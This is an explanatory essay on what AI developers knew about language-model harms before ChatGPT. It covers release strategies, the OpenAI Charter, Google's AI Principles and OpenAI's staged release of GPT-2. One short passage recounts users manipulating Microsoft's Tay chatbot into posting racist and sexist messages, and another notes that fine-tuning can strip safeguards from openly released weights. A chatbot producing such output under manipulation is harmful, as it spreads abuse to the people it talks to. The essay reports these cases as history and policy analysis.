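# What AI developers knew about the social effects of large language models before ChatGPT

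## Language models, their developers, and what counts as evidence of awareness

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Several companies built these models between 2018 and 2022, most far larger than earlier ones, and on 30 November 2022 the San Francisco company OpenAI released one to the public as a chatbot, ChatGPT. By then the developers had spent years writing about the harm their models might do, including fake news, fraud, prejudiced output and lost jobs. They had also made promises about how they would release the models, and had sometimes held them back. Their papers, promises, internal disputes and release decisions are the evidence of what they understood in advance.

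### How a language model works

Training starts with a large collection of text. For its 2019 model, GPT-2, OpenAI gathered 8 million web pages by following links that Reddit users had posted and other readers had rated well (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019). The program takes in a stretch of a page and assigns a probability to every word that could come next (strictly, to every word fragment). An algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually follows. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the program gave to that word. A probability of 0.1 gives an error of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7. Repeating the adjustment over billions of words lowers the average error.

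Training favours numbers that encode some grammar and geography because they improve the model's guesses about the next word. Nobody writes these rules and facts into the program. To produce new text, the program starts with the user's opening text and repeatedly adds a likely next word.

A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and its *weights* are the values those numbers hold once training ends. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, describes a published model as a file of code and a very long list of numbers. Anyone who downloads GPT-2's weights can run the model on their own computer, and OpenAI cannot know what they use it for.

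*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon product reviews, and the resulting model wrote reviews for a given product category and star rating. An *API*, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. For example, a travel firm that builds a customer assistant on GPT-3 sends each customer's question to OpenAI's computers and gets text back, but OpenAI keeps the weights.

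The review writer illustrates the general difficulty that the same model can serve honest and dishonest uses. A shopkeeper could use it to draft sample copy, and a fraudster could use it to fill a website with fake praise. GPT-2 could also do some tasks without fine-tuning. OpenAI tested it this way on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which measures whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. GPT-2 scored 70.7%, compared with a previous record of 63.7% and a human score above 92%. It could also translate and summarise a little, though much less well than the best specialised systems.

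In 2021 a research centre at Stanford University named these models "foundation models" because developers adapt one model to many tasks. The centre's report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), warned that every product built on such a model inherits its defects. Developers reuse a model partly because training costs so much that they need many uses to recover the money, as *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out. Such a model can write almost anything, so its possible harms are easy to list but much harder to forecast. To act, a developer would need to know which harms will happen, how soon and on what scale.

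Predicting the next word only roughly matches what users want. A model trained only on this task may follow a question with more questions, since web pages often do. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers called the training objective "only a proxy". They had people write sample answers and rank the model's outputs, then fine-tuned the model towards the answers people preferred. The researchers added that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse, because it may produce more convincing misinformation on request.

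### The developers

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and added a for-profit company in 2019. Google's researchers published the transformer, the network design behind all the models discussed here, in 2017, and later built the models LaMDA and PaLM. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, built the model Gopher. Google and DeepMind both belonged to the parent company Alphabet, and DeepMind became Google DeepMind in 2023. Anthropic was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, who had helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

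Meta, called Facebook until October 2021, ran a large research laboratory that usually published its models. Microsoft built its own language models and was also OpenAI's main investor from 2019. Cohere, in Toronto, and AI21 Labs, in Tel Aviv, were start-ups that sold access to their own models and had no older business to support them.

### Ways to release a model, and what control each leaves

A developer must decide who may use its model and how. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) placed the options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. More open releases let outsiders study the model more closely but give the developer less control over its use. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) distinguished between controlling what people do with a model and controlling whether they can alter or copy it. Someone who can alter a model can remove its restrictions, so rules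 about use depend on preventing alteration.

A developer that doesn't release its model keeps every kind of control over it. DeepMind described Gopher in a paper but let no outsider use it. Outsiders then see only the examples and test results the company selects, and must largely trust its account of the model's faults.

OpenAI used staged release for GPT-2, putting out four sizes over nine months, smallest first, to give people time to look for misuse before the next size appeared. (Later writers also use the term for opening one model to progressively larger groups, as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).) The developer can stop after any stage but cannot undo a release. The method also fails if somebody else publishes a similar model in the meantime, or if the weights leak. Solaiman cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the company Stability AI, whose weights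 leaked 12 days after a limited release in 2022.

Through an API, a developer can approve customers, forbid certain uses, monitor traffic, limit how much text each customer generates, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. It can also change the rules later, which matters when nobody can predict the uses beforehand. The drawback is that outside researchers can query the model but cannot examine its internals. The developer of a public chatbot has the same technical controls, since the model still runs on its own machines. But a chatbot requires no programming skill, and if anyone can register, the developer cannot vet people before they start.

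Developers who publish a model's weights give up nearly all control over it. A website can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the model keep theirs and can remove any safeguards by fine-tuning. Partial restrictions do not work well. Microsoft's researchers worried that DialoGPT, a 2019 chatbot model, would produce offensive text, so they published the weights but withheld the last piece of code needed to generate text. As Shevlane points out, this stopped only the users who did not find substitute code online, and the rest could use the model without restriction.

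There is still a serious case for openness. If only a few rich companies can examine these systems, those companies also decide whose problems get attention, and independent researchers cannot check their claims. A closed release is therefore not automatically more responsible, and choosing openness does not show that a developer overlooked the risks.

Solaiman found that closed and limited releases became more common after GPT-2, especially for large models from large companies, while models under six billion parameters tended to stay open.

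| Date | Model and developer | Parameters | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | GPT-2, OpenAI | 124 million | Staged release begins with the smallest version |
| May 2019 | GPT-2, OpenAI | 355 million | Second stage |
| August 2019 | GPT-2, OpenAI | 774 million | Third stage |
| 5 November 2019 | GPT-2, OpenAI | 1.5 billion | Final stage, open weights |
| May–June 2020 | GPT-3, OpenAI | 175 billion | Paper in May, API for approved users in June |
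| May 2021 | LaMDA, Google | 137 billion | Announcement only; a limited public trial in 2022 |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1, AI21 Labs | 178 billion | API |
| December 2021 | Gopher, DeepMind | 280 billion | None |
| April 2022 | PaLM, Google | 540 billion | None |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B, Meta | 175 billion | Weights for researchers on request; smaller versions open |
| July 2022 | BLOOM, BigScience (an international research group) | 176 billion | Open weights, with limits on use |
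| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT, OpenAI | Not disclosed | Public chatbot |

OpenAI at first gave the two smallest GPT-2 models as 117 and 345 million parameters, and older accounts use those figures.

### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence of what a developer knew is indirect. It comes from the developer's published analysis, public commitments, internal records and testimony, and actions that required it to give something up.

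Published analysis is useful evidence of awareness because it is dated. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, said that better text generation would advance harmful applications along with beneficial ones, and it discussed misuse and bias at some length. People at OpenAI were therefore aware of these harms by May 2020, but the paper does not show how much weight the company's leaders gave them.

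Analysis of this kind can also serve as publicity. The GPT-2 announcement warned of spam and impersonation, but it also described the model's samples as being of "unprecedented quality" and originally ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Shevlane suggests that technology companies fund research laboratories partly for prestige and marketing, though he admits that he has no firm answer. Researchers also sometimes write about harm because they are required to. In 2020 NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact. Shevlane judged the statements generally poor, and the organisers weakened the rule a year later. A company's silence is no more reliable as evidence of what it knew, since it may know of a harm and not disclose it.

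Outsiders can hold a company to a public commitment. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and it quoted the line when it withheld GPT-2. But promises are easy to make. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) argues that a declaration of ethical intent is informative only if companies that make one behave differently from those that don't, and suggests asking how easily a company could fake it.

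A company can make a promise honestly and later break it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that a government's pledge loses credibility when the officials behind it may leave or change their aims, or when the reward for breaking it grows. Companies face the same problem. When Anthropic amended a core safety principle in 2026, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Another explanation, closer to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), is that competition pushes executives into decisions they would otherwise avoid. The broken promise looks the same from outside in either case, so only evidence from the time of the promise can distinguish the two explanations.

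Evidence of what developers knew comes from emails, memos, court papers and the people who were there. Internal documents are valuable because employees usually didn't write them for the public, but a memo shows what its writer thought and perhaps nothing about what the directors read. Testimony can be biased, because employees who resigned or lost their jobs in a dispute have reason to justify themselves, and those who stayed have reason to protect their employer. Anyone interviewed after ChatGPT's success may also overestimate how much they foresaw.

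Shevlane is unusually frank about the limits of the evidence in his dissertation, one of the fuller sources on 2019 to 2021. He conducted 42 interviews with 37 people and did not take everything they told him at face value. Most of the researchers he emailed never replied, and he thought those who did were probably more interested in AI risk than their colleagues. Several interviewees seemed to see him as a kind of journalist and became defensive. He gave most interviewees pseudonyms, which makes their accounts hard to check. He also discloses that he joined DeepMind in April 2022, before he made his last revisions.

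Costly actions seem to be the best evidence of awareness because they are harder to fake. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal as a statement or action that the sender would lose something by backing down from, and has applied the idea to the release of language models. A laboratory that withholds a model gives up users and some scientific credit, so it presumably has a reason.

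Companies may also withhold models for reasons other than fear of harm, such as protecting trade secrets. Shevlane notes that OpenAI had both commercial and safety motives for offering GPT-3 only through an API. The restriction kept out both propagandists and people who would have used the model without paying. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, a commentator argued that Anthropic gained both moral credit and a commercial advantage in 2026 by keeping a model with strong hacking abilities from general release and publicising the fact. He did not doubt the company's honesty, and mixed motives are probably normal. An action is therefore the strongest evidence of awareness when it lost the company money or time, brought no obvious business advantage, and followed a dated warning about the same harm.

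### Awareness, accuracy and action

There are three separate questions about a possible harm: whether a developer was aware of it, whether the developer's expectation was accurate, and whether the awareness changed what the developer did. The answers often differ. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports a discussion of GPT-3 among researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities. It names education as an area that language models would probably affect, by changing how people write essays and how others evaluate text. This shows that the participants were aware of a possible effect on schoolwork nearly two years before ChatGPT.

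A forecast's accuracy depends on how specific it was as well as on what happened in classrooms afterwards. The prediction "likely to be affected" is hard to get wrong. A forecast that named the kind of school, the year or the number of pupils would have been more likely to be wrong, but far more useful to a head teacher.

Evidence that OpenAI acted on the concern would be something it did differently as a result, such as delaying a release, warning schools, or having a tool for detecting machine-written essays ready on the day of release. A company can correctly foresee a harm and still release the model because it decides that the benefits are larger or that a competitor will release one anyway. It can also spend considerable money to prevent a harm that never occurs.

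## First commitments and warnings, 2015 to 2018

AI developers made their first public statements about harm before any program could write a convincing page of prose. The statements were mostly about AI in general, and their examples involved drones, hacking and fake video more often than text. But the companies later used the same terms to explain their decisions about language models, and some of the statements were promises that outsiders can compare with what the companies went on to do.

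### OpenAI's founding statement

In its launch announcement on 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) said human-level AI could benefit society enormously, but that it was "equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society". It named no particular harm. It promised to be a non-profit with no need to earn a return, to strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and to share any patents with the world. Donors had pledged $1 billion.

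OpenAI's founders saw openness partly as a safety measure. In an interview when it launched, the co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, argued that giving AI to as many people as possible was the best defence against its misuse, because no small group would then hold all the power. Altman admitted he wasn't certain. Other founders soon added qualifications. Andrej Karpathy said OpenAI was not obliged to share everything, and in January 2016 Greg Brockman wrote that everything except the mission was a tactic.

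The wording of the announcement has since changed. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reposted it the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks. In that copy, OpenAI wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The copy on OpenAI's website in 2026 reads "as possible", without "safely". It is unclear when or why OpenAI made the change.

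American charities must describe their mission in their tax filings, so outsiders could check OpenAI's. Gioino (2026) compared the filings in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. In the filings for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". By the 2020 filing, it had removed that promise. It kept the phrase about being free from the need for a financial return until the filing for 2024, released in November 2025, which omitted it.

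### A failed chatbot and an industry forum, 2016

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. Users got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within about a day. Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Lee said his team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this attack.

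Microsoft therefore knew that people would try to abuse a chatbot, but its preparations still failed. Tay was much simpler than the models that followed, and part of the trouble was that it learned from the people who talked to it, unlike GPT-2 and GPT-3. The more general lesson, that a large crowd of strangers will find faults a company's own testers have missed, also applied to those later models. Microsoft could at least end the experiment at once, because Tay ran on the company's own computers.

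Six months later, on 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google with DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a joint body to discuss such problems. In their press release, carried in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the companies said the partnership would improve public understanding of AI and work out best practices, and that they would invite academics, charities and ethics specialists onto its board. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote of the need for "new models of open collaboration and accountability" in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016).

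The members committed themselves to eight broad tenets and to a programme of research that anyone could read. They gave the Partnership no power to inspect members' work or punish those that ignored the tenets. eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* reported that they also ruled out using it to lobby governments for the time being. So outside board members could criticise a company from within the organisation, but the only real sanction was embarrassment. The Partnership on AI still exists and marked its tenth anniversary in 2026.

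### The malicious use of AI

In 2016 most people who worked on AI safety were worried about accidents, in which a system pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Ian Goodfellow, a prominent researcher at OpenAI, disagreed with that emphasis and wrote on Quora on 11 August 2016 that the biggest issue in AI safety was "malicious use of AI by human beings". He argued that because people build AI for different ends, some systems will always have goals that other people oppose, even if every system obeys its owner. People were already using simple AI to defeat CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, and he thought targeted assassination by AI would differ from this only in degree. Shevlane found no earlier use of the phrase "malicious use of AI".

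Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) treated the idea in full in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018. Most of the 26 authors came from universities and policy institutes, especially Oxford and Cambridge. Three worked at OpenAI: Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei. The report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, which people from Google, DeepMind and Microsoft also attended. None of them signed the report, and the authors warned that participants did not necessarily agree with its findings. Their attendance shows only that some employees of those companies had heard the arguments by early 2017.

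Brundage and colleagues started from the premise that AI is *dual-use*, meaning that the same system can serve good and bad ends. A program that looks for weaknesses in software helps both the people defending a network and the people attacking it. Researchers therefore can't avoid the problem just by refusing to build harmful systems.

They next argued that AI could make targeted fraud cheaper. An ordinary fraudster sends the same crude email to millions of people and deceives very few of them. *Spear phishing*, in which the attacker researches one victim and writes a message for that person, works much better but takes skilled labour. A program that could do the research and the writing would let an attacker send tailored messages to large numbers of people. There was already some evidence for this. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had built a system that wrote tweets tailored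 to each target's interests, and a high proportion of the targets clicked on the link. But the authors knew of no publicly documented attack in which real criminals had used AI.

The authors also argued that these capabilities would spread quickly. Drones and powerful computers cost money, but software is easy to copy. AI researchers published most of their methods and much of their code, and others often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks.

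"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", published in February 2018, considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, a period that ended about three months after ChatGPT's release. It suggested that chatbots might win people's trust in long conversations, that political campaigns might send personalised disinformation to voters in swing districts, and that software might write fake news stories much as it already wrote routine sports and financial reports. Developers of language models later worried about similar harms. However, the paper said its scenarios were not definitive forecasts, and it gave no dates or quantities. It covered forged video and audio at greater length than forged text, and it deliberately left out indirect effects such as mass unemployment.

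Brundage and colleagues described several ways researchers could delay or withhold some of their findings, but did not settle whether they should, the question that mattered most for later releases. A laboratory could assess the risks of a result before publishing it, as computer security researchers often do. It could share dangerous work only with organisations that met certain standards. Or it could offer "central access", essentially an API with usage limits and a ban on harmful purposes. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 in much this way two years later.

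They also acknowledged the drawbacks. Secrecy slows research and shuts out honest users. It is unlikely to stop a determined government, which can resort to espionage, though it may stop less capable attackers. Central access also concentrates power in the provider, which some people at the workshop considered the greatest danger. The authors added that companies should not use fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when their real motive was competition. They also said that a laboratory that held something back should publish its reasons so that others could judge them.

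### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI published its Charter two months later, in April 2018. Most of it concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No language model of the next few years came close to meeting that definition, so several of the Charter's strongest promises did not apply to GPT-2 or GPT-3.

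The first group of promises is about who benefits. OpenAI said it would use any influence it had over AGI to benefit everyone, and would avoid enabling uses of either ordinary AI or AGI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It also said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is normally a legal obligation to put somebody else's interests first, but humanity cannot sue, so in practice the directors had to enforce the duty themselves. OpenAI expected to need a lot of money and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and backers.

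That last promise became harder to keep as OpenAI raised more money. In late 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion, which would become debt unless OpenAI restructured. According to Gioino, after the restructuring in 2025 the original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company, Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The mission in the last tax filing is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of non-profit accountability at Tufts University, argues that without an explicit mention of safety it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for it. His concern is reasonable, but the mission at the head of the 2018 Charter was almost identical and did not mention safety either; the Charter's safety commitments were in the clauses below it.

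The best known of those clauses committed OpenAI to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. This is the Charter's most demanding promise, since keeping it could mean giving up OpenAI's business. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and how close it was, and would settle the details case by case.

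In the next clause, however, OpenAI said it had to be at the forefront of building AI to influence AGI's effect on society, because advocacy alone "would be insufficient". The company could use this argument to justify training almost any larger model. In the same clause, OpenAI predicted that AI would affect society broadly before AGI arrived. Jack Clark addressed this period before AGI the same month, when he spoke to a Congressional subcommittee about ethics, the workforce and measuring AI progress (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2018).

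The line about publishing is in the final clause, which covers cooperation with other institutions. OpenAI still published most of its research in 2018, but it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, and expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This was a forecast and did not oblige OpenAI to do anything. It was still a clear departure from the founding statement, and OpenAI quoted it ten months later when it withheld GPT-2.

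The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so all its clauses formally remained in force. By then OpenAI also had five newer principles, which Altman (2026) listed in *Our principles* as democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He did not repeat the Charter's promise to stop and help a rival. The nearest equivalent is his expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI cited the new principles when it set out its public policy agenda in June 2026. As The Decoder noted in *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*, OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to change course under the adaptability principle, though Altman promised to be open about when and why the principles change.

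### Google's AI Principles

Google's AI principles came out of a dispute over Project Maven, under which the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against the work, and in May dozens resigned. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and published its principles a few days later, on 7 June.

Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". There were seven objectives:

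1. AI should be socially beneficial. Google would go ahead where it believed the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks, and would try to make accurate information available.
2. It should not create or reinforce unfair bias, although Google admitted that telling fair bias from unfair is not always simple.
3. Google would build and test it for safety, in some cases in a restricted setting first, and monitor it after release.
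4. People should be able to give feedback, get explanations and appeal.
5. Google would apply its privacy principles and give people an opportunity for notice and consent.
6. The work should meet high scientific standards, and Google would share its knowledge responsibly.
7. Google would try to limit harmful uses, taking into account how easily someone could adapt a technology to do harm, whether it was available elsewhere and how widely people would use it.

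Nearly all of this applies to language models, which can repeat prejudice, state falsehoods and write propaganda on request. But the objectives mostly describe what Google would consider, and it could consider a risk carefully and then accept it. Google could claim to be following the principles whether it released a biased model or withheld a useful one.

Google also listed four kinds of application that it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and technologies whose purpose violated widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google could still pursue a technology in the first category if it thought the benefits substantially outweighed a material risk of harm. The ban on weapons was much firmer, and an outsider who learned that Google was designing one could say that it had broken its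 word.

Google did not name any outside body to check its compliance with the principles. In practice, its employees were the most effective check. They had forced Google to address their objections to Maven before the principles existed, and they could cite the principles in later disputes.

In February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a shorter set and dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, pointed to global competition over AI and said that democracies should lead in developing it. The new version kept the weighing of benefits against foreseeable risks, along with general references to human rights and to avoiding unfair bias. These commitments leave more to Google's own judgement than the bans did, so it is harder for outsiders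 to show that Google has broken them.

### How much the promises mattered

Some people doubted from the beginning whether such texts could bind anyone. On the day Google published its principles, Kelleher (2018) covered them under the headline *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Four months earlier, Brundage and colleagues had asked how to ensure that ethical statements were more than "mere technological 'greenwash'", and suggested that they might include rules on reporting and accountability. Neither OpenAI nor Google included such rules. A co-author of the report who worked at OpenAI later told Shevlane that on publication norms "talk is cheap", and that doing something was harder.

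The argument for speaking early is that someone has to start the public discussion. Shevlane describes the malicious use report as part of the conceptual groundwork for the GPT-2 decision, and says OpenAI was the only prominent laboratory arguing publicly at the time that safety might require it to publish less. Researchers in the field expected to share their code, so a company that withheld a model without warning would have seemed to be breaking the rules, but OpenAI could point to a policy it had announced before it had anything to withhold. Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but he credits it with leading OpenAI to its policy of releasing systems step by step.

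It is harder to show that the texts caused OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2. Some of its staff had been thinking about the risks of open publication before the Charter appeared, and Clark and Amodei, both senior figures at the company, had helped write the report. They might have made the same decision without the Charter. The Charter probably made an unusual decision easier to defend inside the company and in public.

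On balance, the promises seem to have done little to restrain the companies and more to give them room to act as they chose. OpenAI's statement on publishing allowed it to withhold a model but did not require it to, and OpenAI did not have to show that safety was the real reason. It could therefore have used the statement to justify keeping a valuable product from competitors, the abuse that Brundage and colleagues had warned about.

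## OpenAI withholds GPT-2, 2019

Ten months after predicting that it would publish less, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2. When it announced the model on 14 February 2019, it published a technical paper but released only the smallest version, which had about 8% of the full model's parameters. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, called this the first time an AI laboratory had refused to publish its work in full in the name of safety (*OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, The Gradient, 2019). OpenAI released the full model nine months after the announcement, by which time three other groups had published comparable ones.

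### How OpenAI reached the decision

OpenAI developed GPT-2 during 2018, and staff tried out early versions as training went on. A senior member of the company, to whom Shevlane gave the pseudonym Cameron, told him that almost all release decisions at OpenAI began with employees playing with a new system. GPT-2 wrote fluent stories about events that had never happened. Staff described it as "deep fakes for text", after the forged videos that were already causing concern, and asked one another whether this was a problem. Cameron said that most people, including him, were confused. He remembered people telling him not to release the model before the November 2018 midterm elections. Another employee mentioned the misinformation on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 elections.

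The samples improved as training continued. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used GPT-2 on his laptop in an airport to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted the results for colleagues and told them which attempt had produced each one, so that they could judge how much luck was involved. He thought these samples alarmed people much more than the earlier ones had. This informal testing gave people who already knew the model well a good idea of what GPT-2 could write, but hardly any evidence about who would use it to deceive people or whether the deception would work.

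Fear of misuse was only part of the motive. Cameron said that withholding the model was also "a symbolic thing", a stance against the habit of publishing everything. He expected AI to keep improving quickly, and thought that researchers had to start changing their publication norms while the change still looked like a joke, or they would not be ready in five years, when it would matter. Robin, who worked on OpenAI's policy team, agreed that there was "some symbolism" in it. By this reasoning, the decision could be right even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. The decision is also weaker evidence of what OpenAI feared from GPT-2 itself, because some of the fear was about later models.

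In January 2019 Google researchers published a blog post about Transformer-XL, a network design related to the one behind GPT-2, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the applications they found exciting. Cameron and his colleagues concluded that Google was working on the same thing, which added some urgency. He doubted that Google would try an unusual release policy, and thought it was trying to "bury this stuff". He therefore thought OpenAI should "try and frame this" before others began to talk about it. OpenAI also had to go first for the delay to achieve anything.

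Cameron and Robin spoke to Shevlane after the decision, and both had reason to present it as thoughtful. But Cameron volunteered the confusion and the rivalry with Google, which don't flatter OpenAI. OpenAI's original announcement was also hesitant.

### The announcement

OpenAI withheld the larger models, the training data and most of the training code. It listed fake news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing as possible malicious uses, and said the public would need to become more sceptical of text online. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many organisations would do so at first and to give other researchers time to discuss the consequences.

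OpenAI released the small model under a common open-source licence, and added a request that people use GPT-2 responsibly and label the text it produced. Shevlane found no sign that OpenAI tried to enforce this. Robin told him that licences are hard to enforce around the world, for example against authoritarian governments.

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, not to publish the rest of the models. It first described its approach as "staged release" in May, which MIT Technology Review (2019) called a revision of its stance. OpenAI seems to have worked out much of the plan as it went. Cameron said that in April a colleague "successfully freaked me out" by pointing out that the policy team had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about the larger models.

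### Four releases in nine months

Staged release was meant to address an old problem in governing technology, which Shevlane takes from the writer David Collingridge. People learn what a technology does to society only after it has spread, when they can no longer easily change it. Releasing a weak model first might show how people would use a strong one, at less risk. Between releases, OpenAI planned to watch how people used the published versions, have outside experts study the unpublished ones, and find out how many other groups could build the same thing.

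The 124 million parameter version, released in February, was the least able to write coherent text. In May OpenAI released the 355 million version. It judged the risk of misuse to be higher than for the small model but substantially lower than for the largest, and thought many groups could already train a model as good. It also considered how much human work the model needed to produce usable text, evidence of misuse, demand for legitimate uses, and expert advice. It didn't say how it weighed these factors or what finding would have stopped the release.

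In May, OpenAI also published about 250,000 text samples from each of the four sizes of GPT-2 at each setting, so that researchers could work on detecting machine-written text without having the larger models. It began to share those models with selected partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect its text.

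OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version on 20 August. It reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had yet published a model of the largest size. It concluded that coordination between laboratories was difficult but possible. Early research suggested that readers often found GPT-2's articles credible and that detectors made too many mistakes. Although OpenAI said the work on credibility made it more cautious about releasing models in general, it still released this one. In February it had withheld the largest version without promising to release it, but it now planned to publish it within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind.

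On 5 November OpenAI published the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its main reasons were that people found the model's text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, and that there was no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code or actual cases. It conceded that it could not know about every threat. Other groups had already released larger models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give future developers an example of a complete staged release. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

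The comparison with the previous version is a weak ground for release. If a developer publishes models in small enough steps, each will be only slightly more convincing than the last, though the final model may be far more convincing than the first. OpenAI's figures showed a much larger gap between the 355-million-parameter version and the full model than between the full model and the version before it. The lack of observed misuse was better evidence, but it covered only the smaller models and the uses that OpenAI could see.

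### Objections to withholding the model

Many academic researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The company had briefed a few journalists beforehand, and some researchers complained on Twitter that reporters had tried the model before other scientists could. OpenAI was also raising money at the time. Shevlane replies that a laboratory in this position can hardly avoid the accusation, because a new and powerful ability brings both risk and scientific credit, and warning about the risk sounds like claiming the credit.

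Jeremy Howard (2019), of the teaching and research group fast.ai, defended the press coverage in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. He wrote that he had been warning about the misuse of language models for a while, but that people outside the field became aware of the risk only when OpenAI showed them what a model could do. That is a good argument for publicity, but it doesn't show why OpenAI sought it. Cameron's wish to "frame" the subject suggests that the company wanted attention, at least for the question of what to publish.

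Other critics thought nothing about GPT-2 was new enough to withhold. Language models are often tested on *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word at each step, so a lower score is better. GPT-2 scored about 17.5 on a collection of Wikipedia articles, where the previous best was 18.3, and one researcher joked on Twitter that an improvement of 0.8 had made it dangerous. Zhang thought that none of the samples OpenAI had shown were good enough for a malicious user. In the best-known sample, a news story about talking unicorns, the animals have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. Zhang later corrected his essay because he had linked to the wrong set of unselected samples. The right ones were much closer in quality to OpenAI's chosen examples.

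Howard agreed that GPT-2 used no radically new method. But he thought a tool that could greatly enlarge disinformation campaigns deserved discussion however it was built, and everyone he had shown it to outside the field was astonished. He seems to be right that a method's novelty is a poor guide to its effects. But the critics identified a real problem for staged release. AI usually advances in small steps across many papers, so a laboratory will struggle to say which step is dangerous. Shevlane adds that the need to point to something new narrowed the discussion. OpenAI concentrated on writing, where GPT-2 was clearly ahead, and said little about uses such as the surveillance of text, for which Google's earlier model BERT was already about as good.

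A more practical complaint was that withholding GPT-2 was futile. An assistant professor at New York University told reporters that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. Howard estimated that renting 80 graphics processors for a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A patient buyer could instead train the model in ten months on about $20,000 of equipment.

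OpenAI had claimed only that it could delay copying, not prevent it. Howard thought a delay was useful and compared it to computer security, where someone who finds a flaw is expected to let others prepare before publishing the details. But he expected the delay to have the least effect on the attacker he considered most likely, a foreign government, which could easily spend $100,000 on disrupting an election. Small organisations and members of the public would be left without the model.

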